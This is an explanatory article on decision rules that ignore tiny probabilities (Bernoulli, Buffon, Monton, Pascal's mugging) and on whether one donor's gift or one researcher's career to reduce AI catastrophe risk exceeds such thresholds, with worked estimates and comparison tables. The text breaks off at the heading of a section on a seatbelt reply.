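# Rules that ignore tiny probabilities, and whether one person's AI safety work survives them

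## Expected value, tiny probabilities and rules that ignore them

Probability discounting is a family of decision rules under which a person treats sufficiently small probabilities as zero. The Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed it in 1714 to explain why nobody would pay much to enter a game of chance whose expected payoff was infinite. Philosophers revived it in the 2010s to resist arguments in which a tiny chance of an enormous good outweighs every ordinary consideration. It matters for AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing disaster, because one donor or researcher changes the probability of an AI catastrophe only slightly, though the stakes may be enormous. Under probability discounting, that person's work may therefore count for nothing.

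### Expected value

Decision theorists usually rank risky acts by their expected value, which is the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For an act A with possible outcomes o,

EV(A) = Σ P(o | A) × v(o),

where P(o | A) is the probability of o if one does A, v(o) is the value of o, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. An introductory essay, *Tiny probabilities of great value*, gives a simple case. Charity A saves one person for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. Charity A's expected value is 1 life and Charity B's is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives, so a donor who maximises expected value gives to B, knowing that the money will probably achieve nothing.

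Most people can accept that. But the expected number of lives saved is also 10 for Charity C, which has a 0.1% chance of saving 10,000 people, and the essay extends the series to Charity Z, which has a probability of 10⁻²⁶ of saving 10²⁷ people. By expected value, Z is still better than saving one person for certain, because the formula has no cutoff below which a probability is too small to count.

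The usual defence of the formula appeals to the long run. A donor who backed many thousands of independent gambles like Charity B would almost certainly save an average of close to ten lives per gift, because the average result approaches the expected value as the number of gambles grows. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, objects that this argument works only for some gambles. At Charity Z's odds, nobody could make enough gifts for the average to settle, and the policy most likely to turn out best is to save the one person every time. Another defence, which does not depend on repetition, starts from axioms. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy four consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the expectation of some utility function, a numerical measure of how preferable each outcome is. People who want to ignore small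 probabilities have to answer this defence too.

### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

The philosopher Nick Bostrom presents the difficulty as a short dialogue in *Pascal's mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents, 100 livres, the next day. Pascal declines because he thinks there may be only a 1-in-1,000 chance that the man will do so. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents, or 20,000 livres. Pascal declines again because he thinks the man is so much less likely to produce that sum that the larger offer is still not worth accepting.

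The mugger then offers happy days of life instead of money. Pascal measures value in such days, with no upper limit, and counts 2,000 of them as twice as good as 1,000. The mugger claims magic powers that can deliver any finite number of them. Pascal puts the probability that the man has these powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days (10¹⁸) in exchange for the wallet, whose money is worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected return is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 days. Pascal sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet. Every quantity in the offer is finite, so he cannot blame the paradoxes of infinity, as a critic of the historical Pascal's wager on God and heaven might. Bostrom credits the name "Pascal's mugging" to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

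One reply is that Pascal should have kept lowering his credence as the promise grew, as he did with the livres. Kosonen reports two versions of this reply. The philosopher Peter Baumann argued that the probability should fall faster than the utility rises. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that if a promise concerns the fates of very many people, the chance of being the one person who controls them all should shrink in proportion to their number. Hanson's penalty applies less well to an offer of extra days for Pascal himself, since it isn't very surprising for a person to have unusual control over his own future. Baumann's reply protects only people whose credences fall that fast. If Pascal's credence falls too slowly at some size of promise, the mugger can offer that amount.

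The mugging succeeds against anyone who accepts fanaticism. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, defines this as the view that for any finite good x and any non-zero probability q, however small, some finite good y is large enough that getting y with probability q is better than getting x for sure. The size of y can depend on x and q. The matching thesis about losses is that for any finite loss x and any non-zero probability q, some finite loss y is so bad that losing x for certain is better than losing y with probability q.

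Giving something up to avoid an unlikely harm is not in itself fanatical. In Russell's example, Kayla has a cough that is very probably an allergy, but she skips her mother's birthday party in case it is COVID-19, because her grandfather will be there. Few would call her unreasonable. A fanatic holds that such trades are worth making however unlikely the harm is, provided it is great enough.

Someone who rejects this can deny that anything is valuable enough to support such trades, by putting an upper limit on value or on the utility function that guides choice. The standard axioms do yield a bounded utility function. But Kosonen points out that a bound would make saving some very large number of lives for certain better than saving any larger number with a probability of almost one. Probability discounters instead accept that some outcomes are extremely good, but refuse to give a very small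 chance of them its proportionate weight.

### From the mugger to existential risk

Everyday choices can lead to sums like Pascal's, even without a magician. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a stranger in a pub wants Pascal's descendant to buy him a pint, and the case for buying it rests on realistic credences about the infinitesimal chance that everyday acts will affect the future of humanity. Martin Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, borrows from Balfour the example of a shopper choosing between two grocers. The road to one runs nearer some diplomatic buildings, so taking it slightly raises the chance of hitting an envoy's car, keeping the envoy from urgent negotiations and indirectly setting off a nuclear war. Multiplied by the badness of nuclear war, that chance could far outweigh the distance to the shops and the price of the groceries.

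Bostrom made the same kind of calculation in earnest about existential catastrophes, which he defines as events that either destroy intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. An AI catastrophe is an existential catastrophe caused by AI systems. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he conservatively estimated the expected loss from an existential catastrophe at more than 10¹⁶ human lives, leaving out space settlement and digital minds. Lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point (a probability of 10⁻⁸) is then worth at least 100 million lives. His larger estimate, which includes minds running on computers, is 10⁵² lives. He argued that even if this figure has only a 1% chance of being right, lowering the risk by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point (10⁻²⁰) is worth a hundred billion times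 as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. His inputs actually give 10³⁰ lives (10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰).

Numbers like these outweigh almost any present benefit. Russell points to an earlier estimate of Bostrom's, from 2003, on which lowering existential risk by one part in 10²⁴ would be better than directly saving a hundred thousand people. Someone who chose to lower the risk would almost certainly let those people die without preventing a catastrophe. Russell stresses that this choice is less hypothetical than the mugger's, because people can divert money that would prevent thousands of cases of malaria into very slightly reducing the risk of extreme catastrophe from AI, pandemics or climate change.

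### Bernoulli's answer to the St Petersburg game

The proposal to ignore small probabilities is three centuries older than this use of it. On 9 September 1713 Bernoulli sent the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort a set of problems, one of them about a die and a prize that doubles with each throw. The letter opens the *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013), in Richard Pulskamp's translation. Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, simplified the problem in 1728. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins 1 coin if heads comes on the first toss, 2 if it comes on the second, 4 on the third, and so on. The expected winnings are

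½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …,

which grows without limit. A player who maximised expected winnings would therefore pay any finite sum to play, although three times in four the game yields no more than 2 coins. Cramer thought no person of good sense would give even 20. The game takes its name from the St Petersburg journal in which Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli discussed it in 1738.

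Cramer's explanation was that past some point more money gives no more pleasure. If the useful prize is capped at 2²⁴ coins, the game is worth 13, and if pleasure grows with the square root of the money, the fair price drops below 3. Nicolaus Bernoulli disagreed. He thought people refuse to pay 20 coins because they are almost sure to lose them, and that they never consider whether a hundred million coins is much better than ten million. Later theorists found another weakness in Cramer's answer, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. If the prizes grow fast enough to offset the player's declining interest in money, the sum becomes infinite again.

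Bernoulli's own answer, in a letter of February 1714, was that cases of very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls". In 1728 he applied this to Cramer's coin game. He reasoned that a man who will not pay 20 coins to play is treating it as certain that he will win less than 20, and so is treating the prizes of 32 coins and upwards as impossible. The chance of winning one of those prizes is 1/64 + 1/128 + … = 1/32, so the man counts a probability of 1/32 or less as zero. This also excludes the 16-coin prize, whose probability is exactly 1/32, and makes the game worth ½ + ½ + ½ + ½ = 2 coins. (In 1732 Bernoulli included the 16-coin prize and got 2½.) He admitted that the proper cut-off was "impossible to determine", since there is hardly more reason to count a probability of 1/100 as zero than one of 1/99. Cramer replied that he could at least ask himself how much wealth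 he cared about, but could never fix the point at which a probability becomes zero.

Philosophers now call this probability discounting, or Nicolausian discounting, a name that Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting* traces to the philosopher Bradley Monton. Modern versions also scale up the probabilities of the remaining outcomes so that they add up to one. Bernoulli's remaining prizes have a combined probability of 15/16, so scaling raises the value of his game from 2 coins to about 2.13. If Pascal ignores probabilities below a threshold higher than 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger's offer is worth zero days to him, and he keeps his wallet.

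### Required, or only permitted

Defenders of discounting disagree about how binding it is. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, holds that one *should* discount very small probabilities to zero, whatever the utilities at stake. He argues that people who maximise expected utility in cases like the St Petersburg game and the mugging will, with high probability, needlessly end up poor and close to death.

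Nicholas J. J. Smith defended a weaker principle in 2014. For any lottery in any decision problem an agent faces, there is some probability above zero below which the agent *need not* consider outcomes. He argues that decision theory already tells people to ignore outcomes of probability zero, and that no rule for finite creatures can demand infinite precision, so ignoring outcomes within some small margin of zero must also satisfy that rule. The margin may differ between lotteries, which matters because a single fixed margin might let someone ignore half a million one-in-a-million chances together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person can accept this principle, decline to use it, and pay a fortune for the St Petersburg game without being irrational. Martin Smith's theory is also permissive. It lets an agent choose by ordinary expected utility or by a calculation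 that leaves out negligible risks, though he identifies those risks by how much special explanation they would need if they came about, not by their probability.

If discounting is required, and the rule excludes an AI safety donor's chance of helping, then giving for the sake of that chance is a mistake. If discounting is only permitted, the donor has an excuse for keeping the money but does nothing wrong by giving it.

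### One donor and three quantities

Suppose a donor is considering a gift to an AI safety organisation. The baseline risk, p, is the probability of an AI catastrophe if the donor does not give; people who discuss the subject informally call it "p(doom)". The probability shift, δ, is the amount by which the gift lowers that risk in absolute terms, so that with the gift the risk is p − δ. The threshold, t, is the probability below which a discounting rule ignores something. If V is the value that a catastrophe would destroy, the gift's expected value, before subtracting its cost, is

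p × V − (p − δ) × V = δ × V.

The baseline risk cancels out. For someone who maximises expected value, a given δ is worth the same whether catastrophe is likely or remote.

In an invented example, the baseline risk p is 10%, the shift δ is one in a billion and the threshold t is one in a million. The gift therefore lowers the risk to 9.9999999%. With Bostrom's conservative figure of 10¹⁶ lives for V, it saves ten million lives in expectation. If V counts only the roughly eight billion people now alive, it still saves eight. The baseline risk p is a hundred thousand times larger than t, but the shift δ is a thousand times smaller than t.

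Pascal's chance of getting the prize was tiny because the mugger's story of magic was itself incredible, whereas the donor's catastrophe is a realistic prospect and only the donor's chance of influencing it is tiny. In an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen distinguishes three ways a tiny probability might undermine the case for reducing existential risk: the catastrophe may be too unlikely, the scenarios that make the future vast may be too unlikely, or one's own chance of making a difference may be too small. On the invented figures, the first worry doesn't apply to the donor, but the last does. Whether the gift is still worth making under a rule that discounts tiny probabilities depends on several choices.

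1. How large δ really is. One in a billion is a placeholder, and a real estimate has to start from what the money or the work would do.
2. Where to set t. At one in a trillion, the donor's shift would clear the threshold with room to spare.
3. Which probability to compare with t. It could be the probability of the catastrophe, which is large, or the probability that the gift decides whether the catastrophe happens, which is minute.
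4. Whose probability to use. If a thousand donors each make such a gift and the effects add up, together they shift the risk by one in a million, which is exactly t.
5. Whether to adopt a discounting rule at all, given the advice it yields in other cases, and whether to treat it as binding or optional.

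## Estimating how much one contribution changes the probability of AI catastrophe

Nobody can observe δ, the amount by which one gift or one career lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe. History runs only once, and no trial can compare a world with a particular donor to a world without. People who estimate δ therefore split it into factors that are easier to guess, and multiply them:

δ = p × f × s.

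Here p is the baseline risk, f is the fraction of that risk that some larger effort would remove, and s is the contribution's share of that effort. Suppose the baseline risk is 10% and the effort would remove a tenth of it, which is one percentage point. Someone who supplies a millionth of the effort gets credit for a millionth of that point, so δ is 10⁻⁸.

The fraction f is relative while δ is absolute, and the two are easily confused. A programme that removes 1% of a 10% risk lowers it to 9.9%, not 9%. The factors must also cover the same period, so a risk estimated for the whole century should not be multiplied by the effect of an effort that can only affect the next five years.

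The simple product treats every part of the effort as equally useful, assumes that nobody else would have supplied the missing part, and leaves out the possibility of harm. A fuller version is

δ = p × f × s × m × c − h,

where m compares the usefulness of the next unit of effort with that of the average unit, c is the portion of the work that would not have happened anyway, and h is the expected increase in risk from the ways the work could backfire.

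### A donor with $10,000

The standard worked example takes its inputs from Greaves and MacAskill (2021), who argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that the best acts open to us today are mostly those with the best effects on the far future. They put the probability of an AI catastrophe over the coming century at 0.1%. They also estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent the catastrophe in at least 1% of the scenarios where it would otherwise happen. Kosonen applies these figures to Shivani, a donor with $10,000:

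δ = 0.001 × 0.01 × (10,000 / 1,000,000,000) = 10⁻¹⁰.

The probability of catastrophe is one in a thousand. Shivani removes one ten-millionth of that risk, so she lowers the probability by one in ten billion.

Greaves and MacAskill meant these inputs to be low. Experts at the time put the risk at 1% to 10%, and they chose 0.1% as a figure that even a very cautious reader would accept. They had less evidence for the other input, how much AI safety work achieves, and admit that no hard quantitative evidence on it exists. For asteroids, by contrast, astronomers have surveyed nearly all of the sky for the largest ones, and Kosonen can start from a collision risk of 1 in 150 million over the next century, a 1% chance that a collision would cause extinction, and a cost of at most $1.2 billion to find the rest. The same multiplication gives Shivani a δ of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ if she gives to asteroid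 detection. That is a few million times smaller than her δ for AI, but the numbers behind it are much better supported.

The AI inputs are also old. Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median risk estimate was 5%. Using that instead of the 0.1% risk, with everything else unchanged, raises Shivani's δ to 5 × 10⁻⁹.

More recent estimates often state the price of removing one microdoom, a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe. On the 2021 inputs, $1 billion removes ten microdooms, so each costs $100 million. A newer cost-effectiveness model of AI safety work puts the price at about $1.2 million, so $10,000 buys a δ of 8 × 10⁻⁹. One research group's rough funding bar for projects against existential risks of any kind works out at $5 million per microdoom, or a δ of 2 × 10⁻⁹ for $10,000. All three prices come from models full of guesses, but the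 two newer ones suggest that the 2021 estimate of δ is probably too low, by a factor somewhere between 20 and 80.

### How large the effort already is

Estimating a contribution's share requires knowing how much other people are doing, and that has changed quickly. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote, the only major foundation that made AI risk a priority was the Open Philanthropy Project, which spent less than $30 million a year on it. A billion dollars would have covered more than thirty years of that spending. They say in a footnote that this neglect was crucial to their argument, and that they were unsure whether the argument would hold in a world that already spent heavily on such work.

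Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $409 million in 2025 and is allocating $1 billion to catastrophic risks in 2026, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The bulletin's figures for all funders add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected total of about $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals count some money twice, because a few funders give to one another, and both omit what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Funding could grow further. In Semafor's interview *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, the chief executive discussed a projection in which new wealth from the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI adds roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, if its owners give away a tenth of their assets annually. That money would go to every kind of cause, but if one dollar in twenty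 went to AI safety, that would be about $2 billion a year, more than the 2026 total.

Headcounts have grown too, though less steeply. *How many people are working directly on reducing existential risk from AI?*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated that about 400 people worked in the field in early 2023, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff in technical AI safety in September 2025, and another 500 in governance, advocacy and similar work. The technical side was growing by 21% a year.

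That count covers people at organisations known for AI safety, and readers objected that it misses academics and others who do the same research elsewhere. They have a point, since in one tally of frontier-safety papers from 2026, only 150 of 954 had a known safety organisation or funder behind them. Informal estimates now put the whole field at a few thousand people, so 5,000 is a generous round figure.

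### What one more career adds

A simple model from 2023 estimates the effect of one extra career in microdooms. It assumes that the ideal workforce is 100,000 people, that going from nobody to 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, and that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the headcount. With n people at work, the total reduction in risk is

R(n) = 0.20 × ln n / ln 100,000,

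and one more person adds

R(n + 1) − R(n) = 0.20 × ln((n + 1)/n) / ln 100,000.

With the model's workforce of 350, one more person lowers the risk by 0.20 × ln(351/350) / ln 100,000 ≈ 0.0000496, or just under 50 microdooms. This is about half a million times Shivani's original δ, partly because a career is a far larger contribution than $10,000 and partly because the model assumes a baseline risk above 20%.

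The result depends heavily on how many people are already there. Rerunning the same formula with later headcounts gives:

| People already at work | Total reduction in risk (percentage points) | Average per person (microdooms) | Added by one more person (microdooms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 (the model's figure) | 10.2 | 291 | 50 |
| 1,100 (2025 count) | 12.2 | 111 | 16 |
| 5,000 (generous current figure) | 14.8 | 30 | 3.5 |

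On this curve, every doubling of the workforce lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1.2 percentage points. A doubling requires more recruits as the field grows, from 350 when it is small to 5,000 when it is large, so each recruit lowers the probability by less.

The table also shows that dividing the field's total achievement by its headcount overstates what the next person adds. At 5,000 people, the average is more than eight times the next person's contribution (m is about 0.12), because it includes the early recruits who took the most useful jobs. Greaves and MacAskill expect the same pattern for money, since sensible funders pay for the best projects first. They call a proportional share "approximately correct" for a small donor, and think any error is more likely to come from diminishing returns than from increasing ones.

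Returns could also increase. If only a large, well-organised team can solve a problem, the first few hundred people achieve little and later ones achieve more than the average. A logarithmic curve rules this out by assumption. The model also has a straight-line version, in which growth from 350 people to 10,000 lowers the risk by 10 percentage points and each new career lowers it by about 10 microdooms, however many people have already joined.

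The logarithmic approach also works for donations. Estimators often borrow the assumption that each doubling of cumulative effort removes 5% of the remaining risk. Suppose the baseline risk is 5% and the effort so far has cost $5 billion, about twice what the funders in Manifund's bulletin give in 2025 and 2026 together. Shivani's $10,000 then adds about three millionths of a doubling, so her δ is about 7 × 10⁻⁹, close to the figure from the newer price per microdoom.

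### Unequal contributions

A second version of the 2023 model lets impact vary between careers. It assumes that the existing 350 people together lower the risk by 10 percentage points, and that a tenth of them account for 90% of the effect. On these assumptions, the median person removes 31 microdooms, someone at the 10th percentile removes 14, and someone at the 90th percentile removes 269. The mean is 286, which is above the 90th percentile.

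Someone who has no idea where they would rank should use the mean, because a small chance of being exceptional makes up most of the expected value. Someone with evidence of their rank should adjust the estimate, which for most people who have spent a few years in the field means lowering it, often by a factor of about ten. Unlike the logarithmic version, this one divides up what the present workforce achieves, so it measures average impact and wrongly credits a newcomer with work that others have already done.

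### When the outcome turns on a tipping point

A smooth curve may seem the wrong way to model how contributions affect the probability of catastrophe. Perhaps a method for controlling advanced AI is either ready in time or not, and an international agreement either passes or fails. Almost every contribution would then make no difference, while a rare one would decide the outcome.

The estimate of δ is still 10⁻¹⁰ if Shivani's gift matters only when it brings total spending to the level needed to prevent catastrophe. Suppose that in 1% of the scenarios heading for catastrophe, spending would reach that level somewhere within the next $1 billion. If the unknown point is equally likely to be anywhere in that billion, a given $10,000 contains it with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Shivani's gift then decides the outcome only if the world is heading for catastrophe (0.001), the next billion would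 prevent it (0.01), and her $10,000 contains the point where spending becomes enough (0.00001). The probability of all three is 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.00001 = 10⁻¹⁰. Kosonen also interprets δ as the probability that the donation decides the outcome.

In general, let F(E) be the probability that a total effort E is enough to prevent a catastrophe that would happen with no effort at all, and let p₀ be the risk of such a catastrophe. A contribution of size e then has

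δ = p₀ × [F(E + e) − F(E)].

The bracketed term is the probability that the tipping point lies between the effort without the contribution and the effort with it. For a small contribution, this probability is tiny unless the contributor has unusually good information about where the tipping point is. Diminishing returns mean that F climbs steeply at first and then flattens.

Smaller thresholds along the way also average out. Suppose an organisation hires another researcher only when it has a further $200,000. A $10,000 gift has about a 1-in-20 chance of completing that amount, so it buys a twentieth of a researcher in expectation. A donor who learns that the organisation is exactly $10,000 short can expect the same gift to buy a whole researcher. If the gap is $150,000 and no other money is coming, the gift buys no researcher at all.

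### Who would have done it anyway

If Shivani keeps her money, another funder may pay for the project. In that case, her gift frees up $10,000 for that funder to spend elsewhere. The gift still has value, but that value depends on the funder's next project rather than the one she chose. Because large funders are expanding so quickly, this will often be the right way for a small donor to think about a gift. She can do better by finding projects that large funders overlook or cannot support.

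For careers, replaceability depends on the job. Many of the research fellowships through which people enter the field accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and applications to one leading programme have been growing by 80% a year, while the number of working researchers grows by about 25%. A junior researcher who wins a place has probably beaten somebody almost as good. Their contribution is then how much more they achieve in that place than the runner-up would have, plus whatever good the runner-up does elsewhere. Senior researchers who can supervise others and experienced heads of operations are much scarcer, and an organisation that can't fill such a post may be unable to grow. Someone with those skills should use a much higher c than a new graduate.

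### Work that makes things worse

Safety research can raise the risk it is meant to lower. Critics inside the field argue that much past work made AI systems easier to sell and so sped up their development. Published findings can help people who are building dangerous systems, and visible safety teams can reassure politicians who ought to be worried. Some people also think early warnings about advanced AI helped inspire the founding of the companies now racing to build it.

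Greaves and MacAskill reply that it would be "overly pessimistic to insist that success is no more likely than counterproductivity." That is a reasonable defence of a positive δ, but it doesn't establish how much the possibility of harm reduces δ. One model of a small AI safety project, at its default settings, gives a 96.4% chance that the project has no effect and, if it does have one, a 70% chance that the effect is good. If harms and benefits are the same size, the expected benefit is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times what it would be if every effect were good. If the typical harm is more than about 2.3 times the typical benefit, δ is negative and it would be better not to do the work.

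### The calculators of 2026

A student who was choosing a career published a calculator in 2026 that combines most of these steps. Its default settings are deliberately sceptical:

| Input | Default |
|---|---|
| Probability of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% |
| Share of that risk removed by each doubling of cumulative research | 5% |
| Working years before AI matches human abilities | 3.6 |
| Research done in that time, adjusted for inexperience | 1.7 researcher-years |
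| Research done by the whole field | about 15,000 researcher-years |
| Portion that nobody else would have done | 30% |

The adjustment for inexperience counts each of the first two years as 0.3 of an average researcher's year and later ones as 0.7 or 0.8. The resulting 1.7 researcher-years are 0.00016 of a doubling, and multiplying through gives

δ = 0.0075 × 0.05 × 0.00016 × 0.3 ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁸.

The calculator values a career at $13.6 million in donations to highly rated health charities. At its cost of $4,000 per life, that is 3,400 of the 90 billion lives it counts as at stake, which implies a δ of about 4 × 10⁻⁸. This differs by a factor of two from the δ implied by the published inputs, a small gap for estimates on this subject.

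A larger error came to light in May 2026. The student had credited the 0.75% figure to the forecasting group Samotsvety, whose actual 2022 estimate was 25%, and could no longer say where the lower figure came from. Using 25% instead raises δ 33-fold, to roughly one microdoom. The student now endorses the original calculation only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. A reader also pointed out that the calculation has no term for the chance that the work backfires.

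Another rough estimate, meant to show researchers what an hour of their time is worth, divides the whole field's expected reduction in risk by the number of researchers. In the low case, the field has a 1% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point, and dividing by 10,000 researchers gives a δ of 10⁻⁸ each. The central case is a 50% chance of a reduction of five percentage points, divided among 2,500 researchers, or 10⁻⁵ each. Both figures are averages that don't account for diminishing returns, replaceability or harm, so a newcomer's figure would be lower.

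### How far apart the estimates lie

| Contribution and assumptions | δ |
|---|---|
| $10,000, Greaves and MacAskill's inputs | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| $10,000, at $5 million per microdoom | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| $10,000, Greaves and MacAskill's inputs with a 5% risk | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| $10,000, at $1.2 million per microdoom | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Career, low case of the estimate by headcount | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Career, student's calculator as published | 2 to 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
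| Career, student's calculator with a 25% risk | about 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Career, logarithmic model with 5,000 people | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Career, central case of the estimate by headcount | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Career, logarithmic model with 350 people | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The figures for a $10,000 gift differ by a factor of 80, and those for a career by a factor of 5,000. Other assumptions give even lower figures. Greaves and MacAskill consider a person who puts the baseline risk at 0.001% and thinks $1 billion would remove only 0.001% of that risk, which would make Shivani's δ 10⁻¹⁵. They call that combination unreasonable but concede that the matter is contentious.

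The weakest input is f, the fraction of the risk that the work removes. The usual figure of 5% per doubling is an untested guess. A person who thinks that today's research will not carry over to far more capable systems should put f close to zero, even if they are sure that catastrophe is coming, while someone who expects a few breakthroughs to settle the problem could defend a figure many times higher. This input accounts for most of the thousandfold gap between the low and central cases of the headcount estimate, where what the field is expected to achieve differs by a factor of 250 and its size by only a factor of 4. The baseline risk matters more than headcount or replaceability, and the student's mistake alone moved the answer 33-fold, but forecasters have at least surveyed opinion on that risk. Headcount explains little of the spread now that the 2023 figure of 350 is out of date, and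 few people would disagree about replaceability by more than a factor of ten.

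## Choosing the threshold below which a probability is ignored

Estimates of δ range from 1 in 10 billion for a $10,000 gift to 1 in 20,000 for a career. Proposed values for the threshold t vary even more widely, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 quadrillion. The highest would exclude everyone's work on AI safety, and the lowest would exclude almost no one's.

### Four proposed thresholds

The French naturalist Buffon set his threshold by looking for a risk that sensible people already ignore. He explains his choice in a 1777 essay, translated in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'* (Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca, 2010). His mortality tables gave odds of 10,189 to 1 that a man of 56 would survive the next 24 hours, and he observed that a healthy man of that age doesn't worry about dying that day. Since he thought no fear is stronger than the fear of death, he concluded that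 everyone should treat a probability of 1 in 10,000 or less as zero. He added that if a man bought a ticket every day in a lottery with one prize and 10,000 blanks, one could bet him at even odds that he would die before winning.

Daniel Bernoulli objected in a letter of 1762 that the tables include people who are already ill and do worry. He thought the principle implied a threshold nearer 1 in 100,000. Buffon granted that a healthy man's odds might be slightly better than the tables implied, but kept his figure. The historian Edward Gibbon, in *Memoirs of My Life and Writings*, agreed that people ignore such a risk but attributed their courage to thoughtlessness. He asked whether anyone would feel at ease holding one of 10,000 tickets in a public lottery to choose who would die immediately.

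Buffon's number also depends on his choice to measure the risk of death over one day. The same man has a chance of about 1 in 245,000 of dying within the hour, and about 3.5% of dying within the year. He may give no thought to the hourly risk, but he would be unwise to ignore the yearly risk when deciding whether to make a will.

The mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet set his threshold at 1 in 144,768. Kosonen reports that a 47-year-old man's probability of dying within 24 hours was higher than a 37-year-old man's by this amount, and Condorcet thought nobody would worry about the difference.

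Risk managers call a risk small enough to ignore *de minimis*, from a legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Regulators often put the level at one in a million. Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses a one-in-a-million chance of death per year as its guideline for a broadly acceptable risk. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts from a one-in-a-million chance of cancer over a lifetime when it sets clean-up goals for contaminated sites, though it can accept risks of up to 1 in 10,000. A yearly risk of one in a million comes to about 70 in a million over a lifetime, so the British figure is about 70 times the American starting point. Both figures describe the risk to one exposed person, and neither agency meant its figure as a limit on the chance that everybody dies.

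Martin Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, describes two ways of defending such thresholds. Some advocates propose one number for every context, which critics call arbitrary. Others follow Buffon's method and base the threshold on the background risk of comparable harm that people face in daily life. Critics reply that background risks vary between times and places, and that people don't always ignore them. The result also depends heavily on which harm is considered comparable. For human extinction, one candidate is the chance that a large asteroid ends humanity within the next century, which is 1 in 15 billion according to Kosonen's figures. That would set the threshold at about 7 × 10⁻¹¹, more than a million times lower than Buffon's.

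Monton's threshold is lower still, at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. He derives it from the $50 he would pay to play the St Petersburg game. When the prizes start at $2, each possible prize adds $1 to the expected winnings, so he counts the first fifty prizes and ignores the rest. The fiftieth has a probability of 1 in 1.1 quadrillion and the fifty-first 1 in 2.3 quadrillion, and his threshold lies between them.

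Buffon's threshold is about 200 billion times Monton's, a gap of roughly eleven orders of magnitude. If the rule applies to δ itself, the estimates fare as follows:

| Threshold | t | $10,000 gift (δ from 10⁻¹⁰ to 8 × 10⁻⁹) | Career (δ from 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Ignored | Ignored |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | Ignored | Counts only on the two highest estimates |
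| Regulators, 1 in a million | 10⁻⁶ | Ignored | Counts on the three highest estimates, with a fourth on the line |
| Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | Counts | Counts |

On the logarithmic model, a new researcher who joins 5,000 others has a δ of 3.5 × 10⁻⁶. This is above the regulators' threshold but below Condorcet's, so that person's work would count only under the regulators' threshold. Even the δ of 10⁻¹⁵ that follows from inputs Greaves and MacAskill consider unreasonably pessimistic is above Monton's threshold.

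### Acting on one-in-a-million risks

Buffon and Condorcet based their thresholds on risks that people ignore, but people also take precautions against much smaller ones. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours. Airliners can fly and land with one engine out, so the chance that an engine failure causes a fatal crash is well below one in a million per flight. Airlines still train pilots in simulators to handle the failure, and crews go over their plan for it in a briefing before each take-off. A crew would probably cope without the briefing, so each one lowers the chance of a crash by far less than one in a million, yet few passengers would call it a waste of time.

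Civil engineers work with similar odds. Perhaps one building in a million collapses in a given year, and a single careful inspection removes only part of that risk. Such precautions might cost more than they are worth, but engineers can check this by multiplying the harm by its probability and comparing the result with the cost. A rule that excluded such precautions in advance would prevent that comparison.

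Voting involves longer odds. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Nate Silver and the economist Aaron Edlin estimated that the average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. The chance was about 1 in 10 million in the states where a single vote mattered most. People who defend voting as a way of doing good point out that the benefit grows with the population. If the better candidate would make 300 million people better off by $100 each, a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election is worth $500 to the country. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a million has to reject this argument, although they can still vote out of duty or because they enjoy it.

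A chance of 1 in 60 million is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, roughly twice the highest estimate of δ for Shivani's $10,000. Anyone who thinks the voter's reasoning is sound therefore needs a special reason to call Shivani's absurd on the odds alone.

### The seatbelt reply

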